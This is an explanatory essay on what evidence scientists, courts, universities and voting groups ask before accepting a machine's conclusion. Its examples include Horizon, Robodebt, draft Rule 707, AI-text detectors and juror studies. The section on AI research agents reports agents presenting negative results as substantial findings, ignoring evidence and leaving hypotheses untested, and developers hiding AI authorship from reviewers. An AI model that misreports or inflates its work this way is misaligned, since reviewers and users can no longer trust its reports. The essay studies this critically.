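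Forecasters who predict a hurricane's position five days ahead find out five days later how far off they were. In 2025, Google DeepMind began sharing an experimental model of tropical cyclones with the US National Hurricane Center. Older models use the laws of physics to calculate how air and water will move, while DeepMind's learned from records of past weather and storms. The Center routinely compares each model's predictions with the paths storms took. In early comparisons after the 2025 Atlantic season, the new model's track forecasts were among the most accurate, so forecasters had evidence of its accuracy going into the 2026 season.

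The Center's forecasters did not simply repeat the model's output. In October 2025, most of the model's runs predicted that Hurricane Melissa would reach category 5, the strongest category. One forecaster mentioned this in a public discussion but was not yet ready to forecast it, because the storm's track was still uncertain. Melissa later reached category 5. An Atlantic season has only a dozen or so storms, and few strengthen as fast as Melissa did, so the record has the fewest examples of the storms that do the most damage.

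### When the machine does the whole study

AI agents can now choose experiments, run them and write up the results. An agent's paper may contain many inferences, and a reader can't check them all against a single later event. Developers have sometimes submitted such papers to conferences without telling reviewers that an AI wrote them.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that acceptance by peer reviewers is weak evidence. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If reviewers accept one weak paper in five, a developer who submits ten weak papers has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

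Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the original authors to review the results. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and computing power for experiments. They completed all the engineering without help. The original authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had proposed ideas close to the human authors' own, but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for running the model unspent.

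The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also too few to establish a general success rate. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced similar results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

A larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), examined how agents reach their conclusions. It covered more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight scientific domains, such as identifying the ions in a solution. In 68% of the records analysed, the agent obtained a piece of evidence but didn't use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It changed its position because of contrary evidence in only 26%.

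The study used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, which are no longer among the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in the records, including its own, so these percentages are themselves machine-inferred.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way such agents reason cannot justify the knowledge they produce. Someone who judges agents only by their track record might disagree, because careless reasoning can still lead to correct answers. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of records, in tasks that only required carrying out a known procedure, and the best agents did very well on simple versions of those tasks. But on the hardest versions of the tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses about chemicals, even the best combination of model and software scored below 60%. In those two domains, the chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts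 fell below 5%. A scientist would have good reason to doubt these results, whether judging by the agents' reasoning or by their track record.

### A proof needs no observation

Mathematicians can accept a machine's result without observing anything. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check that every step follows from the ones before, whether a person or an AI found the proof. Mathematicians have to trust the checker, and they also have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because a mistake in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one, or into a claim about objects that don't exist.

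### What the fields ask for

| Machine's conclusion | What can check it, and when | When scientists accept it |
|---|---|---|
| A planet causes the dip | A mass measurement, for some stars, perhaps years later | When a false positive is very improbable, or a mass measurement confirms the planet |
| A protein folds this way | An experiment, if someone does one | As a hypothesis where confidence is high; for fine details, after an experiment |
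| This powder contains a new compound | Another measurement, at any time, and a literature search | When other explanations of the pattern fail and nobody has reported the compound before |
| The hurricane will turn north | The hurricane, within days | As guidance, once the model has a good record on past storms |
| An agent has answered a research question | Expert review, and repeating the experiments | No settled rule |
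| The theorem is true | A proof checker, usually at once | When the proof passes and the formal statement is the right one |

Outside mathematics, scientists in these fields ask for a check that doesn't share the machine's weaknesses, and they want to know which other explanations have been ruled out. The false planets and disputed compounds arose mostly because the analysis left out another explanation or gave it too low a probability, such as a star larger than the catalogue showed or a crystal with its atoms mixed up.

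None of these rules requires anyone to follow the machine's steps. Valizadegan and colleagues think that a lack of explanations has made astronomers hesitate to use neural networks, and they developed a way to identify which test influenced ExoMiner most. When ExoMiner rejected a signal, the reason this method gave matched the one in an existing catalogue about 79% of the time. But they validated the 301 planets by score and a few fixed exclusions, without using these explanations. This approach is close to Durán's view that a reliable process can justify belief in its output.

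The fields differ most in what they can do while they wait for confirmation. Astronomers can leave 2,000 probable planets on a list of candidates indefinitely, and a biologist can design an experiment around a predicted protein before anyone has confirmed its shape. A hurricane forecaster has to publish a forecast within hours, and people on the coast have to decide whether to leave without knowing if it is right.

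## What proof do courts and public bodies ask of a machine's conclusion?

Courts and public bodies usually either presume that a machine is right unless the person affected shows otherwise, or require whoever relies on the machine to show first that it is reliable. The difference matters most when only one side can examine the machine. Courts in England and Wales convicted hundreds of innocent people under this presumption. American judges have spent several years drafting a reliability requirement for artificial intelligence, but it may never take effect.

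### A shortfall at the Post Office

Horizon, the system behind those convictions, was accounting software, not AI. It recorded the transactions at each Post Office branch and calculated how much cash and stock should be there. If the sub-postmaster who ran the branch counted less, the Post Office could infer from the shortfall that the sub-postmaster had taken the money, even if nobody had seen it happen.

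Suppose a branch correctly holds £15,000, but a fault makes Horizon count a £2,000 deposit twice. Horizon will report that the branch should hold £17,000, and the sub-postmaster will appear to be £2,000 short. Horizon would show the same shortfall if someone had taken £2,000 from the safe. Only someone who can examine the system's records can tell which happened.

According to an article in Solicitors Journal, the Post Office knew that Horizon had bugs that sub-postmasters could not have noticed, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 700 sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2015. One of them, Seema Misra, blamed the computer for the shortfalls at her branch but could not show what had gone wrong. She went to prison for theft while pregnant. In 2019, a group of sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates proved in a civil case that Horizon was unreliable. The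 Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the rest.

### How the law came to presume that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced document out of court unless the party relying on it could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. That party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have presumed since 2000 that a computer was operating correctly. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working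 correctly.

Thimbleby notes in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that the presumption speeds up litigation and spares courts a technical inquiry into every system. But the barrister Paul Marshall, whose criticism Solicitors Journal describes, argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either visible to operators or caused by their typing mistakes. Neither was true of the Horizon bugs. The Post Office had argued for the change in its response to the Law Commission, and it began prosecuting people on Horizon evidence in the year the change took effect.

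Even a presumption that is nearly always correct can mislead a court about the cases that reach it. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software reports a serious shortfall that doesn't exist once in every 10,000 balances. That makes 52 false shortfalls a year. The software gets 99.99% of the year's half a million balances right, but courts see only the shortfalls. If 50 sub-postmasters a year really steal, about half of the serious shortfalls are false.

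A defendant's failure to find a fault may be only weak evidence that the software worked. If the Post Office withholds its records, she might find a real fault 5% of the time, so her failure to find one has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, in favour of the software. If an independent engineer with full access would find 90% of faults, the engineer's failure has a ratio of 1 / 0.10, or 10. Under the presumption that the computer was working properly, both failures count equally.

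It is less clear that section 69 would have saved the sub-postmasters. *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice's announcement of a review, blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and warns that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. The old test was also easy to pass. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills, although she was not a computer expert. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was robust, and could probably have found somebody to testify to that. But that witness would have had to make a positive claim, answer questions about it, and risk prosecution for perjury if it was a lie.

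### Reviewing the presumption

In January 2025, the British government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The Ministry of Justice suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud and plagiarism detectors. It wanted to exclude what a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs, video and breathalyser readouts. This is close to the distinction between an inferred conclusion and a recording. Breathalysers don't fit that distinction well, since they calculate how much alcohol is in someone's breath, but courts hear many drink-driving cases and the government was worried about delay.

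Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argued in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that the burden should move to the prosecution, especially for opaque AI systems. Members of the House of Lords sought a similar change through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026, they proposed bringing back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The more flexible version they debated on 10 March would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

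Baroness Kidron argues, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, that computer evidence is too widespread to be left above the law. The usual objection to a new burden of proof is that almost every criminal case now involves such evidence, so the courts would slow down. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the minister on how other countries handle it. France requires a party to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said that the criminal courts in these countries had not ground to a halt.

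The amendment's sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it that day. Arbuthnot had met the minister and understood that she meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. He thought this might be right but told the House, in the debate reproduced on Parallel Parliament, that it would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

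He may be right about that. In June 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, agreed that they could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law (*Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, 2026). Computer evidence was not on the agenda. If the same limit applies to it, new rules could make prosecutors disclose more and sooner, but judges or Parliament would have to end the presumption. In September 2026, 17 months after the call for evidence closed, the Ministry's page still carried no response to it.

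Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March that the first appeal over a Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and that the Post Office was opposing it. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

### A debt made by averaging

In Australia, a public body shifted the burden of proof without going to court. From 2015 until late 2019, the government used income averaging to claim back welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. This was not AI either, as the main calculation was a division by 26.

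The welfare agency, Centrelink, based people's benefits on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt spread each total evenly over its period and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose, in a simplified version of the rules, that someone with no earnings receives $500 a fortnight, and that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Anna works for the first half of the year, earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, correctly reports no earnings, and receives the full benefit.

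| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What Anna earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on that assumption | None claimed | $50 |
| Debt | None | $450 |

Anna earned $26,000 in the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100), or $50. The program concludes that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and that she owes $5,850, when in fact she owes nothing.

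Her annual income would be $26,000 whether she had worked as she said or had earned $1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, so that figure has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence between the two possibilities. Averaging can also err in the other direction. Someone on benefits all year who earns $200 every second fortnight should lose $50 in each of those fortnights, or $650 in all, but the program would calculate no reduction from her average of $100 a fortnight.

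A mismatch between two sets of records can still be a good reason to look further. Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff treated it that way and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the agency wrote to the recipient and asked her to confirm or correct the figures. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from a job she had left years before, the agency could treat the average as her real income. This left her to disprove a debt the agency had not established. Payroll records contained direct evidence of her earnings, and the agency had legal powers to obtain them that she lacked.

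In November 2019, the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income could not prove a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. The next year it promised to refund about A$720 million collected on some 470,000 debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The agency had calculated the averages correctly, but it was wrong to accept them as proof of debt.

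### An American rule for machine conclusions

In American federal courts, before admitting an expert's opinion under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge must find it more likely than not that the opinion will help the jury, is based on enough data, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. But a party might try to avoid this test by presenting a program's conclusion without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition system and has no idea how it works. Nobody can cross-examine the system, and cross-examining the witness would reveal nothing useful about it.

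The judges and lawyers on Furman's committee therefore drafted a new Rule 707. It would require a machine's output, when offered without an expert, to meet the standards for expert testimony if the same output would count as expert opinion coming from a person. The judiciary published the draft for comment in August 2025. After reading the comments, the committee rewrote it to say that a party must ordinarily bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and must notify the other side in advance. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

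Under the notes to the redraft, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. An electricity customer with storage heaters would want to know the same things about a sensor tested mostly in modern flats. The judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but an expert can overcome this by describing the system's training and producing studies that show a low error rate. The draft therefore allows a good track record to make up for opacity, much as Durán does, but the party relying on the machine must produce that record.

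The National Law Review reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared the published version would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts have long admitted without trouble. Other critics objected that a large company can afford experts more easily than an injured worker can. The Department of Justice cast the only vote against publishing the rule. It argued that Rule 702 already covers such evidence and, in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation".

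Some opponents thought the rule too weak. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the rule's wording would let in more unreliable evidence, not less. This is plausible because a rule that sets out how to use a machine without an expert may encourage people to try it. The redraft partly answers this worry by requiring an expert. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Law360 reports that both civil and criminal litigators have warned that judges accept such evidence at face value.

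In May 2026, the committee decided against publishing the redraft and arranged for technology experts to examine it in the autumn. The committee above it let that decision stand in June. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts, meeting in Boston in October, struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from those of ordinary software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Ontario has gone further with a similar idea. Its rules committee has sent the attorney general a proposal that would require parties to disclose the AI system they used, how it was trained and what prompts they gave it, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

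The first draft of Rule 707 covered "machine-generated" evidence, but most commentators found that too broad, so the redraft covers only artificial intelligence. A rule limited to AI might well have left out Horizon and Robodebt, the two systems in this section that did the most harm. Neither system learned from data or was hard to understand in principle. They were opaque to the people accused on the basis of their output because someone else held the records or set the rules. A test based on who can check the machine would cover both systems, regardless of the technology.

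### Essays that software says a student did not write

Universities also have to decide what proof to require when a program reports that an AI wrote a student's essay. Nobody saw the essay being written. Many detectors infer the author from how predictable the wording is, because language models tend to produce predictable wording. They can therefore wrongly flag an essay that a person wrote in plain, common words.

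Error rates for AI-text detectors vary widely. Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, has claimed that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven other detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Those were early detectors, and some later ones are much more accurate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found error rates close to zero for one commercial product.

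The table shows what a flag is worth if 10% of essays are AI-written and the detector catches 80% of them.

| Human essays wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | AI-written essays flagged, per 1,000 essays | Human essays flagged, per 1,000 essays | Probability that a flagged essay is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 5% | 16 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 61% | 1.3 | 80 | 549 | 13% |

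Even in the first row, one flagged student in ten is innocent. Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation in 2023, when it switched off Turnitin's detector. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so a 1% error rate could have meant about 750 false accusations. A university that doesn't know how many of its students write in a second language can't tell which row applies.

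In October 2025, Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them concerning AI. The university said these figures were substantially overstated. It also said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating, including every case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

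An accusation can still harm a student whose case is later dismissed. Students told the ABC that the university had asked them for handwritten notes and internet search histories to show that they had done their own work. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript showed "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs. Like the recipients of Robodebt letters, these students had to find old records to dispute what a machine had inferred. The quarter of cases dismissed can't be treated as the detector's error rate, because some of those students may have cheated and some of the others may not have.

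Turnitin tells universities not to use an AI-detection score as the sole basis for action against a student, and many universities have adopted the same rule. How much the rule protects students depends on what other evidence the university accepts. A lecturer's suspicion adds little if it rests on the same bland, predictable wording that set off the detector. Earlier drafts of the essay, or a conversation in which the student explains her argument, are much better checks because they don't depend on the wording of the final version.

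Even if a detector were almost never wrong, the rule would let a student who had an AI write her essay go unpunished if she left no other trace, despite evidence stronger than most witnesses can offer. This would not harm honest students directly, but they would compete for grades with those who went unpunished. A university could reasonably accept this drawback while it has no independent record of how its detector performs on its own students.

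### What jurors make of an algorithm

When a judge admits a machine's conclusion, jurors decide how much weight to give it. Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, tested this with software that compares bullets. A gun barrel leaves fine scratches on a bullet, which an examiner normally compares by eye under a microscope with those on another bullet. The software scans the scratches in three dimensions and produces a score between 0 and 1, where a high score suggests that the bullets came from the same gun.

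The researchers analysed answers from 569 American adults, recruited online, who read testimony about an attempted robbery and passed both attention checks. The only evidence against the defendant, Richard Cole, was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun found in his car. The researchers varied the examiner's conclusion (match, no match or inconclusive), whether the testimony included the algorithm's result, and whether it came with pictures.

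| Examiner's conclusion | Algorithm's score, when included | Participants who would convict |
|---|---|---|
| The bullets match | 0.989 | 112 of 182 (62%) |
| Inconclusive | 0.34 | 13 of 191 (7%) |
| They do not match | 0.034 | 10 of 196 (5%) |

Participants responded strongly to the examiner's conclusion. Adding the algorithm barely changed how likely they thought it was that Cole was guilty, and it had no detectable effect on how reliable, credible or scientific they found the evidence. They also did not seem to mistake the match score for the probability of guilt, which the researchers had worried about.

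This is weak evidence that algorithms don't sway jurors. Overall, 89% of participants put the reliability of the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven categories, which left little room for the algorithm to raise it. Only 75 people read about a match with the algorithm and 107 without it, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference in convictions. The algorithm's results also always agreed with the examiner's, which left jurors less to decide than if the examiner had reported a match and the program had returned 0.34.

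Participants were less sure that they understood the algorithm. Of the 259 who read about it, 65 said they had understood everything about how it worked, compared with 99 who said so about the examiner's method. These self-ratings may be a poor measure of what they understood, but participants still rated the evidence as reliable despite their lack of confidence.

Many of those who refused to convict after a match seem to have reasoned carefully. On average they thought it 76% probable that Cole's gun had fired the shot, but only 60% probable that he had committed the crime. The anti-inference bias may partly explain their caution, but the distinction is sound, because somebody else could have used the gun, whether a person or a program matched the bullets.

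Rogers and Vanderplas cite other experiments that give more reason for concern about how people handle a program's numbers. In 2018, Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich tested a statistical fingerprint program that gave its results as likelihood ratios. Mock jurors gave much the same probability that the defendant had left the print whether the ratio was 10 or 100,000. For a juror who starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 10 should raise it to about 1%, and a ratio of 100,000 to about 99%. Jurors who treat the two alike will convict too readily on the weaker result or acquit too readily on the stronger one.

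In 2001, Jonathan Koehler found that people more often believed a suspect was the source of DNA when they read the statistic as a probability than when they read the same number as a frequency. He also asked how many people in a population of 500,000 would match by chance. If one person in 1,000 matches, for instance, the answer is 500. Of those given a frequency, 61% answered correctly, compared with 42% of those given a probability.

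Rogers and Vanderplas had an expert explain the algorithm, as developers of DNA software did when it was new, so their experiment doesn't show how jurors would treat the evidence that worried the drafters of Rule 707, a conclusion from a program that nobody in the courtroom can explain. The drafters suggested that judges in such cases warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Rogers and Vanderplas gave no such warning, but they plan to add instructions from a judge and tougher cross-examination about error rates. These additions should make it easier to see whether an algorithm changes anyone's mind.

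## What happens when a group disagrees about whether the machine's inference is enough?

When a group votes on whether to accept a machine's conclusion, the result usually reflects one member's standard for how probable the conclusion must be, and the voting rule determines which member's. More evidence helps when members disagree about how probable the conclusion is, but much less when they disagree only about whether wrongly accepting it would be worse than wrongly rejecting it. A group can also agree too easily, because members who all follow the same machine can no longer catch its errors.

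### Three things to disagree about

Suppose the leak detector goes off in a building with several owners, who must decide together whether to dig up the floor. Before the alarm, Asha thought that 2% of floors like this one hide a leak. Ben, who remembers how old the pipes are, put the chance of a leak at 20%. Both accept the detector's advertised error rates, so each independent alarm multiplies their odds of a leak by 18.

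| Independent alarms | Asha's probability of a leak | Ben's probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% |
| One | 27% | 82% |
| Two | 87% | 99% |
| Three | 99.2% | 99.9% |

After one alarm, the gap between them grows from 18 to 55 percentage points. Further alarms bring them together, as evidence eventually does if people agree on how strong it is and nobody started out completely certain.

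Owners may instead disagree about how reliable the machine is. Carl also starts at 2%, but he suspects that the detector goes off for 45% of sound pipes, not 5%. For him an alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 2, so two alarms raise his estimate to 8%, while Asha's rises to 87%. Another alarm won't settle their argument and may even favour Carl, because a detector as bad as he suspects would go off about seven times as often as the one Asha assumes. The owners need to know how the detector performs on pipes whose condition has been checked. If they try it on 20 pipes that a plumber has found to be sound and it goes off once, that result is more than 3,000 times as probable under Asha's false-alarm rate of 5% as under Carl's 45%.

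People who agree on the probability can still have different thresholds. Digging would close Dana's shop for a week, while a leak would ruin the books that Asha keeps in the cellar. Alarms can't show that either is wrong about her own costs, though enough of them might push the probability above both thresholds and end the argument until the next floor. An agreement to share all the costs equally would do more, because it would give Asha and Dana the same threshold.

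Similar disagreements about reliability arise in court. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes a mock-jury study in which people's beliefs about laboratory errors and tampering affected how much weight they gave a DNA match. Juries also seem to require more evidence to convict than judges do. When researchers asked judges how they would have decided the criminal cases in front of them, the judges favoured conviction where the jury acquitted more often than they favoured acquittal where the jury convicted.

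Hans also describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, and their views ended up more polarised. Evidence is therefore a poor way to settle an argument if people judge its quality by whether they like the conclusion.

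### Five owners and one vote

Suppose that five owners agree on the probability of a leak but have thresholds of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

| Evidence | Probability of a leak | Owners who would dig | Decision by majority | Decision if digging needs all five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 27% | 2 | Leave the floor | Leave the floor |
| Two independent alarms | 87% | 4 | Dig | Leave the floor |
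| Three independent alarms | 99% | 5 | Dig | Dig |

Under majority rule, the owner with the 50% threshold always decides. If digging needs a unanimous vote, the owner with the 90% threshold decides. If leaving the floor alone needed one, the owner with the 10% threshold would decide, and the owners would dig after one alarm. Even if the owners choose a voting rule for its fairness, they are also choosing a threshold for digging.

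Some groups must be unanimous to decide either way, as American criminal juries must. Under that rule, these five would deadlock after one alarm and again after two. A court can hold a new trial after a deadlock, but if there is a leak, water keeps running while the group is deadlocked.

None of these rules reliably leads to the cheapest choice. With the householder's original threshold of 10%, the majority wrongly leaves the floor alone after one alarm. With the 90% threshold for the pipe under the Roman mosaic, it wrongly digs after two alarms.

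The wording of the question matters too. Asked after one alarm whether there is a leak, all five owners should say there probably isn't, but two will say yes if asked whether to dig. A committee that votes on whether the machine is right therefore applies a threshold of about 50% to every member, whatever the members think about the costs.

### When everybody follows the same machine

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose that five people answer yes-or-no questions and that each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

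10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 84%

(The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or four people are right.)

Suppose the group has a machine that is right 80% of the time. Each member would do better by adopting its answers, but if they all do, the group is right only 80% of the time. Over 1,000 questions, each member would get about 100 more right, while the group would get about 37 fewer right.

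| Members who adopt the machine's answer | Average accuracy of a member | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% |
| One | 72% | 86% |
| Two | 74% | 85% |
| Three | 76% | 80% |
| All five | 80% | 80% |

A group of five that decides by majority is right most often when one member follows the machine and the other four rely on their own judgment. Once three members follow the machine, the other two votes can't change the result. The group could be right even more often, about 88% of the time, by voting first and using the machine's answer only when the vote splits three to two.

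These figures assume that one person's mistake doesn't make mistakes by the others or the machine more likely. This is often untrue of real groups. Suppose that on half of the questions all five people rely on the same clue and give the same answer, which is still right 70% of the time. The majority is then right about 77% of the time overall, and the group would be right more often if it left every question to the machine. The two approaches are equally accurate when members share a clue on about 27% of the questions.

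A group therefore has the most to lose from sharing a machine when its members have different information. Using different apps doesn't keep the members independent if all the apps run on the same model.

### Do groups use the advice better than individuals?

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three. All of them predicted whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw each defendant's age, criminal record and other details, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a program that several American states have used. The groups discussed each case in an online chat and had to reach a consensus.

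| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Made a correct prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed COMPAS more often, whether it was right or wrong. The small difference in accuracy could be due to chance. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants the researchers had selected, so it could not have helped anybody much.

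The chats suggest why groups relied on the program more. Some members cited it to support what they already thought. Others used it to end a disagreement, like the participant who wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Nearly half of the groups had only two members, so when they disagreed there was no majority. Using a machine to break a tie makes sense if it is more reliable than the members and they have already formed their own views. In this experiment, members saw the program's prediction from the start, and it was only slightly better than a coin toss.

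Groups did have some advantages. When they correctly rejected a prediction, they were more confident than individuals who did the same. Groups were also about equally accurate for Black and White defendants, while individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants. But assignment was not fully random, because 22 of the people working alone did so only after the researchers failed to form a group for them.

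A smaller experiment found the opposite pattern of reliance. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 logic puzzles to master's students, who worked alone or in teams of four. A simulated AI gave advice that was right on 13, or 68%. Wrong advice misled teams less often than it misled individuals. Teams got 75% to 79% of the answers right, compared with 69% for individuals with the same AI.

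The type of task may explain the difference. A team member who solves a puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can demonstrate that a defendant will reoffend. The students also answered each puzzle alone before they saw the AI's advice, so they had their own view to defend.

In the teams that talked before consulting the AI, errors fell more after the AI's advice than after discussion, although Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers improves performance more than anything else they tested. Combining the members' separate answers would have produced 38 errors. Discussion reduced this to 32, and a further minute with the AI's advice reduced it to 19. The sample is also very small. The paper reports six teams, although some of its figures imply seven, and the teams' lead over the AI alone was not statistically significant.

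Natali and colleagues describe earlier research on radiologists who were less accurate than an AI at first but outperformed it when the researchers combined the radiologists' judgments by majority vote. The radiologists read the images separately, so the result may not apply to a team discussing a patient. On a hospital ward, the machine's output may also not count as an independent vote, since a score like CONCERN's partly reflects the nurse's own notes.

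### Adding somebody to argue

One way to make a group question a machine is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view regardless of their own. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave this role to a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an early language model. They formed 120 online groups, which again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. This time, each person made a prediction alone before seeing the AI's, and then the group discussed the case and decided by majority vote.

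The researchers tested four versions of the chatbot. It argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority's first opinion, and it either raised objections once at the start or kept responding during the discussion. Only the version that kept arguing against the AI's prediction significantly improved accuracy. The improvement was small (0.135 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.269). Because the study tested four versions, a result that is barely significant could easily be due to chance.

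None of the chatbot's versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. The researchers had trained the AI without any Black defendants who had fewer than ten earlier offences, and it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. Groups needed the most help with these cases, but the improvement came mainly from other cases. The chatbot had no information about the gap in the AI's training, so it could not warn the groups.

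A chatbot instructed to oppose every prediction will object to right and wrong ones alike, so the fact that it objects doesn't indicate whether a prediction is right. Any useful evidence must come from what the chatbot points out. Sometimes it corrected a misunderstanding about a defendant, but at other times it repeated itself until people ignored it. Participants who had argued with the most helpful version rated their own performance lowest, so how well a discussion seems to have gone is a poor guide to the quality of the decision.

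According to *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which examines a chatbot as devil's advocate in groups with unequal power, dissent lacks authenticity when a person is assigned to voice it, and it can make the group less willing to accept that person. *Voice for the Voiceless*, which studies a similar system, reports that senior members had much the same experience whatever role the AI played, while junior members' experience varied a good deal. This matters because a junior member may be the only person who has noticed something wrong with the machine's conclusion.

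### What jurors gain from talking

Jurors often have to judge a scientific conclusion that none of them could have reached alone. Hans and her collaborators showed mock jurors a trial in which experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA from hairs on a suspect's sweatshirt. They tested the jurors' understanding before and after deliberation. Jurors with less formal education understood less at first and gained the most from deliberating.

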